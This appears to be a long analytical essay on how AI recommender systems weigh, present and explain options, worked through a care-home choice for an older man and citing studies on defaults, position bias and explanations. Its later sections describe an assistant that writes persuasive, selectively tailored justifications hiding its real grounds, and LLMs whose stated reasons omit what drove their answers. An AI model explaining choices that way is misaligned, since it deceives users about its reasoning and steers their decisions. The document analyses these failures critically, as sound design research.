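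Suppose the safety score measures how many hours a day staff are on site, but Tomas's real worry is lying on the floor with nobody knowing. If safety were scored by that worry, the nursing home would still score 95, but his own home might score 85 instead of 45, provided his visiting carers supply an alarm. With the inferred weights, the overall value of his own home would rise from 57.75 to 77.75, just above the nursing home's 77. A system could therefore weight safety correctly and still recommend the wrong home. Asking Tomas what he pictures when he says "safe" would help more here than asking how much safety matters to him.

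### The argument that weights seldom matter

Dawes's main argument would make careful weighting unnecessary. He compared experts' predictions with weighted sums of the same information. In one study, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois tried to predict the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual grades:

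| Method | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Student judges | 0.33 |
| Weighted sums with random weights | 0.51 |
| Weights fitted to data, then tested on new cases | 0.57 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |

The researchers decided only whether each measure should count for or against a student, and set the size of its weight at random. The resulting weighted sums still did much better than the judges. Equal weights did slightly better than fitted ones, which are unstable unless there are about 15 or 20 cases for each measure.

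This works because of the *flat maximum*. Accuracy falls so slowly around the best set of weights that quite different weights give nearly the same results. If two measures are unrelated, a sum that counts the first double and one that counts the second double have a correlation of 0.80. On this view, people contribute by choosing the right measures and knowing whether higher or lower is better on each, and the exact weights hardly matter.

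Dawes also describes a 1970s dispute over which bullet the Denver police should use. The police wanted one that was better at stopping an attacker, and opponents feared worse injuries. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders, so two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, suggested equal weights. The resulting bullet stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and all sides accepted it.

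### Options that are good at opposite things

Dawes notes that the result holds as long as the measures aren't negatively correlated. A year earlier, McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, had argued that real decisions nearly always break this condition. If one applicant has both the best grades and the best test scores, the choice is easy. Once the options that are worse on everything drop out, those that remain are good at different things. The goals also differ, because prediction has to be roughly right about every case, whereas a decision has to pick one.

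He gives an example with many options and two attributes, where the best available combinations form a quarter circle. Someone whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 should choose the option that scores 0.95 on the first attribute and 0.32 on the second, for a value of 0.79. Using equal weights would lead them to choose the option that scores 0.71 on both, which loses 10% of that value. Swapping the two weights would lose 40%.

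McClelland used the Denver bullets to make the opposite point from Dawes. Only three of the 80 bullets tested could rank first on a weighted sum of stopping power and avoiding serious injury. On scales from 0 to 1, their scores on those two measures, in that order, were (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). The first bullet ranks first if the weight on stopping power is below 0.33, the second if it is between 0.33 and 0.54, and the third if it is higher. Equal weights therefore select the second. For someone whose true weight on stopping power was 0.7, the second bullet would have a value of 0.45, about 65% of the third's 0.7. Equal weights settled the dispute in Denver, but they may not have matched the true weights of everyone involved.

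The result is milder for the cars. In Newman's figures, the Volvo came first under three of the four weighting schemes he tried, and a BMW came first under equal weights. This contradicts what he writes in his summary, that three schemes each produced a different winner. By the club's weights, the BMW was worth 59 points and the Volvo 68, so choosing the BMW would mean a loss of 13%.

Tomas's options are close to McClelland's worst case. Across the three homes, the correlation between independence and safety is −0.97, so moving weight from one to the other helps one home about as fast as it hurts another. Suppose the weight on closeness stays at the inferred 0.25 and the weight on cost at 0.1, which leaves 0.65 to share between independence and safety:

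| Weight on independence | Weight on safety | A: nursing home | B: assisted-living flat | C: own home with visiting carers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (inferred) | 0.5 | 77 | 64.75 | 57.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 69.5 | 63.75 | 62.75 |
| 0.304 | 0.346 | 65.45 | 63.21 | 65.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 58.25 | 62.25 | 70.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 50.75 | 61.25 | 75.25 |

The top choice switches from the nursing home to his own home when the weight on independence reaches about 0.30, twice the inferred weight. Even then, safety has the larger weight. Tomas could truthfully say that safety matters slightly more to him than independence and still be better off at home, because the two options differ more on independence than on safety.

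Part of Dawes's argument still holds. McClelland found that the losses are usually small if the weights are in the right order, and suggested that ranking the attributes might be enough for most decisions. If Tomas ranks independence first, safety and closeness joint second and cost last, the ranks convert to weights of 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1. His own home then scores highest, at 70.25. A man whose weights were 0.32 for independence and 0.33 for safety would rank safety first. Rank weights would then favor the nursing home, but he would lose only 2 points by choosing it. Tomas lost 23.5 points under the system's weights because they put independence third when it should have been first.

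### Ranking when the weights are uncertain

A system that knows only a range for the weights can still rank the options. Minimax regret, which chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss, takes four steps:

1. List the weights that fit what the person has said. Here, independence could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.5, with safety taking the rest of the 0.65.
2. For each option, find the weights in that range under which some rival beats it by the most. In an additive model, this always happens at an edge of the range, so the system has to check only the two ends.
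3. Record that largest gap as the option's worst-case regret.
4. Choose the option with the smallest one.

*Stochastic acceptability analysis* counts how often each option wins. The system draws thousands of sets of weights at random from the range, ranks the options under each set, and reports how often each option comes first, second and third. If every weight on independence between 0.15 and 0.5 is equally likely, the two methods give these results:

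| | Worst-case regret | Comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A: nursing home | 24.5 | 44% |
| B: assisted-living flat | 14 | 0% |
| C: own home with visiting carers | 19.25 | 56% |

The flat is again the minimax regret choice. It never ranks first but ranks second in about four draws out of five. The other two homes split first place, which is a good reason to ask Tomas another question if he can answer one.

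The analysis can also average the weights under which each option wins. The nursing home's average weights are about 0.23 for independence and 0.42 for safety, while those for staying at home are about 0.40 and 0.25. Tomas might find it easier to respond to descriptions of two people with these priorities than to a percentage.

A single answer can change which option the system recommends. Suppose the system asks Tomas to choose between his own home and the flat, and he picks his own home. This rules out any weight on independence below about 0.27. The worst-case regret of staying at home falls to 4.7 points, and minimax regret now selects it. But if he misreads the question and picks the flat, the system rules out his true weights, recommends the nursing home and reports a worst-case regret of zero.

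*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) describes a method designed to tolerate such slips. The method samples many possible sets of weights and counts how many of the person's answers each set contradicts. It keeps every set whose count is within a chosen margin of the lowest, then looks for an option that is best under all the sets it kept. With a margin of one, Tomas's slip alone wouldn't eliminate his true weights.

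If a program picks each weight separately between 0 and 1 and then rescales them to add up to 1, too many of the resulting sets have nearly equal weights. People with strong priorities would be underrepresented, so an option that suits them would seem to win less often than it should.

Acceptability figures also depend on the range from which the system draws weights. If it had drawn the weight on independence from between 0.1 and 0.35, staying at home would have come first in only 18% of draws. Such a figure mostly reflects what the system assumed beforehand, or a range that adaptive questions had already biased, though it can easily be mistaken for a finding about Tomas.

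### How well language models apply tradeoffs

A current LLM can easily multiply four scores by four weights. It is less clear whether an assistant that has read Tomas's priorities in a conversation ranks homes by them. There is little direct evidence. In 2025, *LISTEN to Your Preferences* said that how best to use LLMs to help people choose from large sets of items was understudied, and more recent studies mostly measure tradeoffs that the models supply themselves.

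Those studies give some reason for caution. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, the attribute that a model named as decisive matched the one that best explained its choices only 61% of the time. A separate judge's numerical scores for the attributes were also only partly informative.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a paper on travel choices, reports that people valued each additional floor at about HK$22 and that every model's valuation was well below that. All the models also tended to favour one of the two labels, "option A" or "option B", regardless of what the options contained. An assistant with that bias could reverse a close ranking of homes because of their labels alone.

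Neither study gave a model a user's weights and checked whether it followed them, but a developer can test this with Tomas's case. Given the scores and weights of 0.25 for independence and 0.4 for safety, the model should rank the nursing home first. With weights of 0.35 for independence and 0.3 for safety, it should rank his own home first. The developer should run both versions several times, swapping the labels and the order of the homes. If the ranking doesn't change with the weights, or changes with the labels, the model isn't applying the weights reliably.

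The simpler solution is to let the LLM talk to Tomas and fill in the table, and have ordinary code work out the sums. That removes this source of error, though the LLM can still put the wrong numbers in the table.

### Finding the change that would alter the choice

A system with explicit weights can report how far they would have to move before the top choice changed. It takes weight from one attribute, gives it to another, and notes when a different option comes first. Starting from the inferred weights, which favour the nursing home, the results for Tomas are:

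| Weight moved | Amount needed | New first choice |
|---|---|---|
| From closeness to independence | 0.14 | Flat |
| From safety to independence | 0.15 | Own home |
| From closeness to cost | 0.245 | Flat |
| From safety to cost | 0.275 | Own home |
| Any other single move | – | No change possible |

The two smallest changes both add weight to independence, so the system should ask about that first. Whether 0.15 is a small change depends on how uncertain the weights are. Here, the inferred weight on independence is wrong by 0.35, more than twice that amount. A developer could estimate the likely error by measuring how far people's weights shift when the same question is reworded.

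The UK guide's steps include a similar test. In its worked example, option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5. Moving ten percentage points of weight onto the second criterion puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. However, the guide gives C a score of 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the later ones. With a score of 40, C would reach only 75 and A would stay ahead. Scores need the same testing as weights, and in this example the discrepancy in C's score matters more than the change in weights.

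Once the system has found a switching point, it can use it to form a question. Suppose it describes two homes that cost the same and are equally close to Tomas's family. In one, he cooks, goes out and has visitors whenever he likes, but help could take half an hour to reach him after a fall. In the other, staff set the times for meals and visits, and help arrives within five minutes. If the homes differ by 40 points on independence and 35 on safety, they are worth almost the same at the switching point, because 40 × 0.304 and 35 × 0.346 are both about 12.

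Tomas's choice between them therefore shows which side of the switching point he is on. By his true weights, the first home is better by 13 points, so he should find the question easy. Someone close to the switching point would find it hard but lose little whichever home they chose. A second question could set independence against closeness in the same way to test whether the flat should come first.

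This check can only reorder the homes on the list, so it can't reveal a missing option. If Tomas's own home were missing, the top choice would switch from the nursing home to the flat once the weight on independence reached about 0.34. The system would ask him a sensible question about that switch, and his honest answer would lead it to recommend the flat.

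## Order and defaults in the presentation

A typical screen would show Tomas the three homes ranked by the inferred weights, with their scores, from the nursing home at 77 points down to his own home at 57.75. It would also label the nursing home "best for you" and tick it in advance. Tomas can see all three options and pick his own home with one extra click, but the order, scores, label and tick all come from the same wrong weights, and each could push him towards the nursing home.

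Without a recommendation, Tomas would pick his own home. If 40% of people in his position keep the ticked option and the rest choose as they would have anyway, the expected regret is 0.4 × 23.5 = 9.4 points. It falls to 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points if the flat is ticked instead, and to zero if his own home is ticked.

In this case the presentation carries an error from earlier stages, because the same screen would have favoured his own home if the weights had been right. The presentation would itself be an entry point if it ticked the nursing home regardless of the ranking, for example because most 78-year-olds had accepted that option.

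### Four routes from the screen to the choice

People may pay less attention to items further down a list, or accept a ticked option because changing it takes effort. They may also read a tick or label as advice from someone who knows better. Finally, a displayed score can act as an anchor, a number that pulls a person's own judgment towards it. These routes need different remedies, and a developer can separate them by changing one feature at a time:

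| Route | What Tomas might do | Change that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Less attention to lower items | Read closely about the nursing home and skim the rest | Shuffle the list, with no tick, label or scores |
| Less effort in accepting | Press "continue" because he is tired | Make accepting and changing take the same number of steps |
| Perceived endorsement | Assume the system has worked out what suits him | Tick an option at random and tell users so |
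| Anchoring on a score | Think better of the nursing home because it got 77 | Show the scores only after he has rated the homes |

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) analyses 58 comparisons from earlier research. Two coders judged how far each study's design suggested that someone endorsed the default, made it easier to accept, or made it seem like the status quo. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed endorsed or seemed like the status quo, but ease made no detectable difference.

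That doesn't show that effort is unimportant, because the studies hardly varied it. Governments do vary it. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then required a notarised statement. The coders also worked from descriptions of the studies, not from what participants had thought.

Tomas already lives in his own home, so he may compare the other two options with it and dwell on what he would lose by moving. This tendency to favor the status quo may help him, but it would work against a man who would be better off in the nursing home.

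### How much defaults change choices

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations across 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no decisions, people were about 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option if they had to opt out of it than if they had to opt in. The results varied widely. Defaults had a significant positive effect in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in ten and backfired in two. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and seemed smaller for environmental choices.

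The 27 points are the gap between two opposite defaults, so they don't show how either compares with having no default. An organ-donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) included all three conditions. Agreement to donate was 79% when people had to choose without a default, 82% when donation was the default, and 42% when non-donation was the default. The default that matched what most people wanted therefore raised agreement by 3 points, while the opposite default lowered it by 37. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 47% of the people who would have agreed without a default did not agree under the non-donation default.

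The assumption that 40% of people like Tomas would keep the wrong home is therefore possible, but probably high, because ticking a box in an experiment commits people to much less than leaving their home does. If 27% kept the wrong home, the expected regret would be 6.3 points.

Researchers also disagree about how much to trust the published averages. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens et al. (2022) combined 447 effects of "choice architecture", which means changing how a decision is presented without removing options. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, and they acknowledged moderate publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often.

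Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for that bias with a different method in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and estimated the average effect at 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. For the category that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, so the evidence was inconclusive. They also noted that some interventions might work even if the average effect was zero.

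The main objection to both papers is based on that variation. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argued that the 447 effects were too varied for their average to mean much. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) adds that the correction assumes true effects follow a bell curve. A curve centred near zero implies that almost half of all such interventions backfire, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. The data alone can't show whether researchers left many failures unpublished or whether most true effects are small and positive and a few are large.

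Replication Index also calculates that the average among effects in the intended direction is still 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This offers limited reassurance, because an average that leaves out every effect in the wrong direction would be above zero even if interventions backfired half the time, and a designer can't know in advance whether a new screen will backfire. The argument has continued into 2026, when Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues reached a similar negative conclusion about environmental interventions in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

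Defaults have better support than most of these interventions. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their average of 0.68, and their correction raised it to 0.80. But they warned that their tests are less reliable when results vary this much. The findings support the conclusion that a default can change many people's choices, but 0.68 isn't a reasonable forecast for Tomas's screen.

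### Order without relevance

The first item on a list usually gets more attention, but it is often also the best match, so counting how often users choose it can't show how much its position mattered. Randomising which items come first separates the effect of position from the effect of match quality.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose a book to receive. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. In one condition, a chat assistant put the promoted books first in a row of recommendations and described them neutrally. Readers chose a promoted book 26.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When a search engine moved promoted books towards the top, readers chose one 22.4% of the time, which was not clearly above 20%. The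 difference between chat and search could also be due to chance.

Position alone had a modest effect, but readers rarely noticed it. When asked which books the assistant had favoured, their accuracy was 3.6%, counting those who noticed no bias as zero. Telling the assistant to argue for the promoted books had a much larger effect than moving them, raising the share to 61.2%.

In another experiment, reported in *The Basic B*** Effect*, people chose films, books or podcasts from lists in random order or in an order set by ChatGPT. The order made no significant difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. It could still have led people to choose different items that were about as unusual and varied.

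Longer lists probably leave more room for position to matter. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and LLM agents saw songs in random order across 48 positions, and the results suggest a much larger position bias in people than in the agents. Tomas has three homes to read about, so he is less likely to overlook the last one than he would be with a directory of 48.

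### When an assistant reads the list

An assistant could read that directory for Tomas and bring him one recommendation, so he may never see the directory himself. Its order can then affect the advice without his knowing.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI agents shopping on a mock website. Each page showed eight products in two rows, and the researchers randomised their positions, prices, ratings and badges. They estimated that if Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column instead. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain text list. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, its bias moved from the bottom row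 to the top.

The agents had no information about the buyer, so habits of this kind could influence their choices more. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that GPT-4o chose the first of two products in 56.3% of trials overall, but in about 65% when little else distinguished them. They also measured how much more the first product could cost before the model stopped favouring it. For models that responded to price, the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price. For GPT-4o mini it was worth 14%, and for two models that largely ignored price, more than 80%.

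A model that falls back on position when it sees little difference between two options can make a serious mistake if they look similar only because it doesn't know the person's values. An assistant that has learned nothing about how Tomas weighs independence against safety could rate the nursing home and his own home about equally, although they are 23.5 points apart for him.

The size of the bias also depends on the model. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), moving a hotel from first place to a lower one reduced its chance of being recommended by 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points on average. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. Many of the models in these studies are no longer current, so a developer should test the one in use. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026)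 finds the same bias when a model ranks a whole list, so even the order Tomas sees may partly reflect the order in which the assistant read the homes.

### Labels and scores

A "best for you" label adds a claim that the system knows what suits Tomas. AI agents respond strongly to such claims. In the mock shop, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance that an agent would select a product from 10% to between 19.9% and 42.6%, depending on the model. Allouah and colleagues assigned the badges at random, so the badges contained no information about quality. A badge in a care directory could similarly sway an assistant, which might then pass the recommendation on as its own.

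People also defer to an AI system's opinion. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 participants made a diagnosis, heard an AI system's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the system disagreed with them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. Deferring can make sense in medicine, where the system may know more than the user. Tomas has less reason to defer about how much his independence matters to him, but the label doesn't show whether it is based on facts about the homes or a guess about his values.

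Displayed scores can influence even someone who ignores the label. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and others, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether a recommender's predicted rating changes how much people say they like something. Two of them used television programmes. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) summarises the earlier research as showing that these predictions significantly influence people's ratings and economic behaviour, and tests other ways of displaying ratings to reduce that influence.

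For Tomas, the displayed scores are 26 points too high for the nursing home and 16.75 too low for his own home. If seeing them moved his judgment a fraction a of the way towards each score, he would prefer the nursing home when:

51 + 26a > 74.5 − 16.75a

This is true once a exceeds about 0.55. Anchoring would have to be very strong to reverse his choice by itself, but weaker anchoring would narrow his own home's lead, so the tick or the label could more easily reverse it. A system can avoid this by letting him judge the homes before it shows any scores. It could also leave the scores out, since a figure such as 57.75 suggests a precision that the weights don't have.

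### When a personalised default helps

Defaults can also protect people from their own mistakes. Someone who is tired, or who finds eight care contracts hard to compare, may do better by accepting a good suggestion. *The Limits of Defaults* cites a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when it was the default and 50% when it wasn't, and many of those who didn't join probably lost money as a result. A default fitted to the individual should do better than one default for everyone, if the system has understood that person.

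To compare a default with a neutral presentation, let k be the share of people who keep the default whatever it is. Let R_D be the average regret of the default option and R_N the average regret when the same people choose without one. If those who don't keep the default choose as they would have done anyway, then:

Expected regret with a default = k × R_D + (1 − k) × R_N

This is lower than R_N whenever R_D is lower than R_N. The share of users who keep the default determines how much good or harm it does, but not whether it helps. If accepting the default also saves effort worth e points, the condition becomes R_D < R_N + e.

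Suppose people choosing a home by themselves lose 3 points on average through haste or confusion. If a wrong default costs 23.5 points, a right one costs nothing and 40% keep either, the results are:

| Share of people given the wrong default | Average regret of the default option | Expected regret with the default | Expected regret without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 10% | 2.35 | 2.7 | 3 |
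| 20% | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3 |

If we ignore effort, the default helps on average when it is wrong for fewer than 3 / 23.5, or about 13%, of people. The limit would be higher if people noticed bad defaults. For example, if they kept a wrong default only half as often as a right one, and both groups would otherwise lose 3 points, the default could be wrong for up to 23% of people and still help. The organ-donation figures are a reason not to count on people noticing.

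A default can help people on average and still cause a few of them a large loss. At an error rate of 10%, it saves about 0.3 points per person. Tomas would have chosen perfectly without the default, so he gains nothing from it and has an expected loss of 9.4 points.

Sorting a list needs much less accuracy than ticking an option by default. Suppose one person in ten takes whichever home is listed first. Tomas then loses an expected 2.35 points if the list is sorted by the inferred weights, and 1.18 if the order is random. A man who really has those weights loses nothing with the sorted list and 1.05 points with a random order. Sorting is therefore better on average if the ranking is right for more than about 53% of people, while the default had to be right for about 87%. The system has to list some home first, but it doesn't have to tick one.

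### Randomised tests and active choice

Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues point out that no single intervention of this kind has the same effect in every situation, so developers need to measure the effects in their own system. They can do so by randomly varying the presentation for some users. If 70% of users choose to stay at home when that option is first and 55% when it is last, the difference of 15 percentage points is due to position, because the order was assigned at random.

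The effect of the default needs to be measured separately, by showing some users the system's usual tick and others no tick while varying the order independently. For a decision as serious as moving house, developers shouldn't tick options at random, since that would expose people to a bad default just to measure its effect. The random-tick test in the earlier table belongs in a study with hypothetical choices.

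Small effects take many users to detect. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), detecting a rise from 20% to 27% takes about 570 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 50% to 77% takes about 46. A service that advises a few hundred people a year could therefore detect a large default effect but would probably miss a modest order effect.

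Comparing users who have clearly stated their values with undecided users also helps. A tick that sways only undecided users may be helping them. If it equally sways people who have said that independence comes first, it is overriding what they told the system.

When the test subject is an AI agent, averaging its choices across presentation orders can mislead. An agent that always picks the first of two homes will choose each home half the time if the order alternates. Buecheler and colleagues warn that this result looks like indifference, so developers need to report the two orders separately.

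When the stakes are high and the preference model is uncertain, the system should require an active choice, with nothing preselected and no way to continue until the user picks an option. For Tomas, it could describe the three homes at equal length, in random order and without scores, ask which he would choose, and then offer its recommendation if he wanted one. *The Limits of Defaults* gives some support for this, since most people in the organ-donation experiment agreed to donate when they had to choose. Jachimowicz and colleagues left forced choices out of their analysis, so their average doesn't measure how much the method would help.

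The system should decide whether to require an active choice based on how often it has been wrong about real users, not on how confident it is about the current one. With its earlier 5% prior on "independence first", it would calculate an expected regret of 1.2 points from ticking the nursing home by default. That is well below the 3 points people lose when they choose by themselves, so it would tick the wrong home for Tomas. If its past advice had been wrong for 20% of users, the same calculation using that rate would give 4.7 points, and the system would leave the box unticked.

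Active choice takes time, and some people will put off a hard decision or pick anything to get past the screen. The system should therefore let Tomas save his place, ask for help or say that he isn't ready. If he never answers, he will usually stay where he is, which suits him but could be dangerous for someone who can no longer manage alone. If he is in hospital and can't go home without a care plan, the system should tell him the deadline and what will happen if he doesn't choose.

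## Explanations tailored to inferred values

Even if the system doesn't preselect an option, Tomas will probably ask why it recommends the nursing home. A good answer would show him the wrong weights behind the ranking, but a persuasive answer could hide them.

A system with explicit weights can work out its real grounds by multiplying each inferred weight by the difference in score between the nursing home and his own home:

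| Attribute | Nursing home's score minus own home's | Inferred weight | Effect on the nursing home's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +50 | 0.5 | +25 |
| Closeness to family | +30 | 0.25 | +7.5 |
| Independence | −75 | 0.15 | −11.25 |
| Cost | −20 | 0.1 | −2 |
| Total | | | +19.25 |

### How a system fits reasons to a person

A system can turn this table into very different explanations without stating anything false. It might mention safety and closeness but leave out independence and cost, which count against the recommendation. It can then describe the attributes it mentions in terms of a value it presumes the person holds. For example, it might describe night staff as "peace of mind" to a man it has classified as anxious, or as "not having to call your daughter" to a man it has classified as proud.

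The choice of facts can even reverse a conclusion. In an example from *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026), an LLM judged whether a Netflix viewer would play something from a recommended row. Given the same viewing history and row, it reached opposite answers depending on which parts of the history it stressed in its reasoning.

In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) distinguish explanations in the strict sense, which describe how the system arrived at a recommendation, from justifications, which describe why the option may appeal to the user. Both can be useful, but it is a problem when a system writes a justification afterwards and presents it as the explanation.

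LLMs often give reasons for their answers that leave out what actually influenced them. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how these models reason, describes experiments in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer. The model gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order. An assistant that favoured the nursing home because it came first in a directory could likewise tell Tomas that the reason was safety.

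### Three explanations for the nursing home

| Explanation | What Tomas reads | Relation to the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "The nursing home came first because I assumed that safety matters most to you. Your own home is much better for independence, and it would come first if independence mattered to you as much as safety." | Gives the main reason on each side and the assumption that decides between them |
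| Tailored to safety | "Staff are there day and night, so someone would reach you within minutes if you fell. You and your family could stop worrying." | Gives the main reason in favour, but treats a guess about his values as settled and omits independence |
| Tailored to independence | "You've always run your own life. With staff doing the cooking, cleaning and laundry, your days would be your own, and you wouldn't have to rely on your daughter." | Presents as a reason in favour something that counted against the nursing home |

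The faithful explanation accurately gives the reasons for a mistaken ranking, including the assumption Tomas needs to correct. If he corrects it, his own home moves to the top. The safety version makes the assumption harder to correct, because he can agree with every sentence without learning how much weight the system gave safety.

The independence version is the most misleading because it describes his values correctly. Suppose he once mentioned that he likes to run his own day. The ranking used weights from an old profile, but the LLM that writes the explanation has access to the whole conversation and picks up the remark. The remark was evidence that the weight on independence was too low, but the system uses it to argue for the nursing home instead of correcting the weight. The wrong weights are a carried error, while the misuse of the remark is a new error introduced by the explanation.

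The argument about housework may still be sound. Freedom from chores is a kind of independence, and the nursing home's score of 20 may not have accounted for it. If so, the system should raise the score and rank the homes again. Under Tomas's true weights, the score would have to rise from 20 to 67 for the nursing home to tie with his own home. Having someone else do the laundry is unlikely to justify that increase, since the staff would also decide when he eats.

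### Matching a person's decision or their reasons

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied how people respond to advisors that argue this way. Their 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in a 21-item questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma set two values against each other, such as caring for a friend and doing well at work. The researchers checked which value the participant had scored higher and treated the option it supported as the one the participant's values favoured. They didn't ask what the participant would do.

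Three AI advisors replied to every dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision:

| Advisor | Recommended | Argued from | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched on both | The favoured option | The participant's higher-scoring value | 31% |
| Matched on decision | The favoured option | The competing value | 29% |
| Matched on reasons | The other option | The participant's higher-scoring value | 40% |

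The most popular advisor therefore treated participants as the independence version treats Tomas. In one dilemma, someone who works in corporate finance and has a family to support is offered an art residency. The advisor told participants who put self-direction above security to stay in the job, arguing that "Choosing your path includes refusing to be rushed by someone else's timetable."

It led the advisor matched on both by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 13.7) and the advisor matched on decision by 10.1 points. When participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would say, no advisor was clearly ahead.

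Participants could also refuse all three advisors for these tasks. They refused 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to edit, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The consulting and acting figures cover the same six tasks, including apologising to a friend and screening job applicants, so the difference reflects the advisor's role. The drafting figure comes from different situations. People whose questionnaire answers showed a stronger preference between the competing values also more often refused to consult an advisor or let one write a draft.

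The 40% could mean that shared language lowers resistance, so that people will listen to an unwelcome recommendation if it appeals to something they care about. That would make the independence version especially dangerous for Tomas. But speaking the participant's language made no detectable difference when the advisor recommended the favoured option (31% versus 29%). If the language matters, it may matter only when there is resistance to overcome.

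Park and colleagues suggest instead that people want an advisor to challenge them on their own terms, as a devil's advocate would. Of the two advisors that shared participants' reasons, the one with the opposing recommendation was more popular, which gives this some support. It could also explain the rise in refusals, since people may welcome a challenge while the decision is still theirs but not want the challenger to act for them.

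The experiment can't distinguish between these readings, because none of its advisors recommended the other option for the competing value. If such an advisor had been just as popular, shared language could not explain the result.

A simpler possibility is that participants largely ignored the reasons and picked an advisor whose decision they liked. Two advisors recommended the favoured option and together received 60% of the choices, split almost evenly. The only advisor that recommended the other option received the remaining 40%. One would expect these shares if participants preferred the favoured option 60% of the time.

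This is plausible because the researchers inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire, in which 88% of participants put concern for others above personal success and power. In half the dilemmas, the advisor matched on reasons was therefore mostly telling people to take the better-paid job, or to skip a friend's party and prepare for work. Its advantage seemed larger in these dilemmas, and some participants may have already wanted to do what it recommended. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a value profile may not match what a person would decide. Asking participants for their own decision before showing them any advice would settle much of the question.

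None of this shows that the advisor changed anyone's mind. Participants said whom they would ask, not whether they would follow the advice.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Other experiments have measured whether people follow advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time when it came with an explanation and 69.9% when it didn't. The explanations didn't help them notice wrong advice, which they overrode 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

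Their decisions still improved by about 3 percentage points, because the system they followed was usually right. Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it was correct.

As with a default, the value of such an effect depends on how often the system is right. Suppose an explanation makes everyone 5 percentage points more likely to accept the nursing home, and that anyone who rejects it stays at home. Tomas's expected regret rises by 0.05 × 23.5, or about 1.2 points. A man who does have the safety-first weights gains 0.05 × 19.25, or about 1 point. The explanation helps on average only if the nursing home is right for more than about 55% of the people who receive it.

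Several reasons that support the same conclusion can be especially persuasive. Some participants in the car experiment also saw one verdict from the photographs and another from the technical details. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the system more, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. When the verdicts conflicted, behaviour hardly changed. An explanation could give Tomas three reasons for the nursing home, such as night staff, an alarm by the bed and his daughter's peace of mind. These would seem independent, but all three depend on the same guess about how much safety matters to him.

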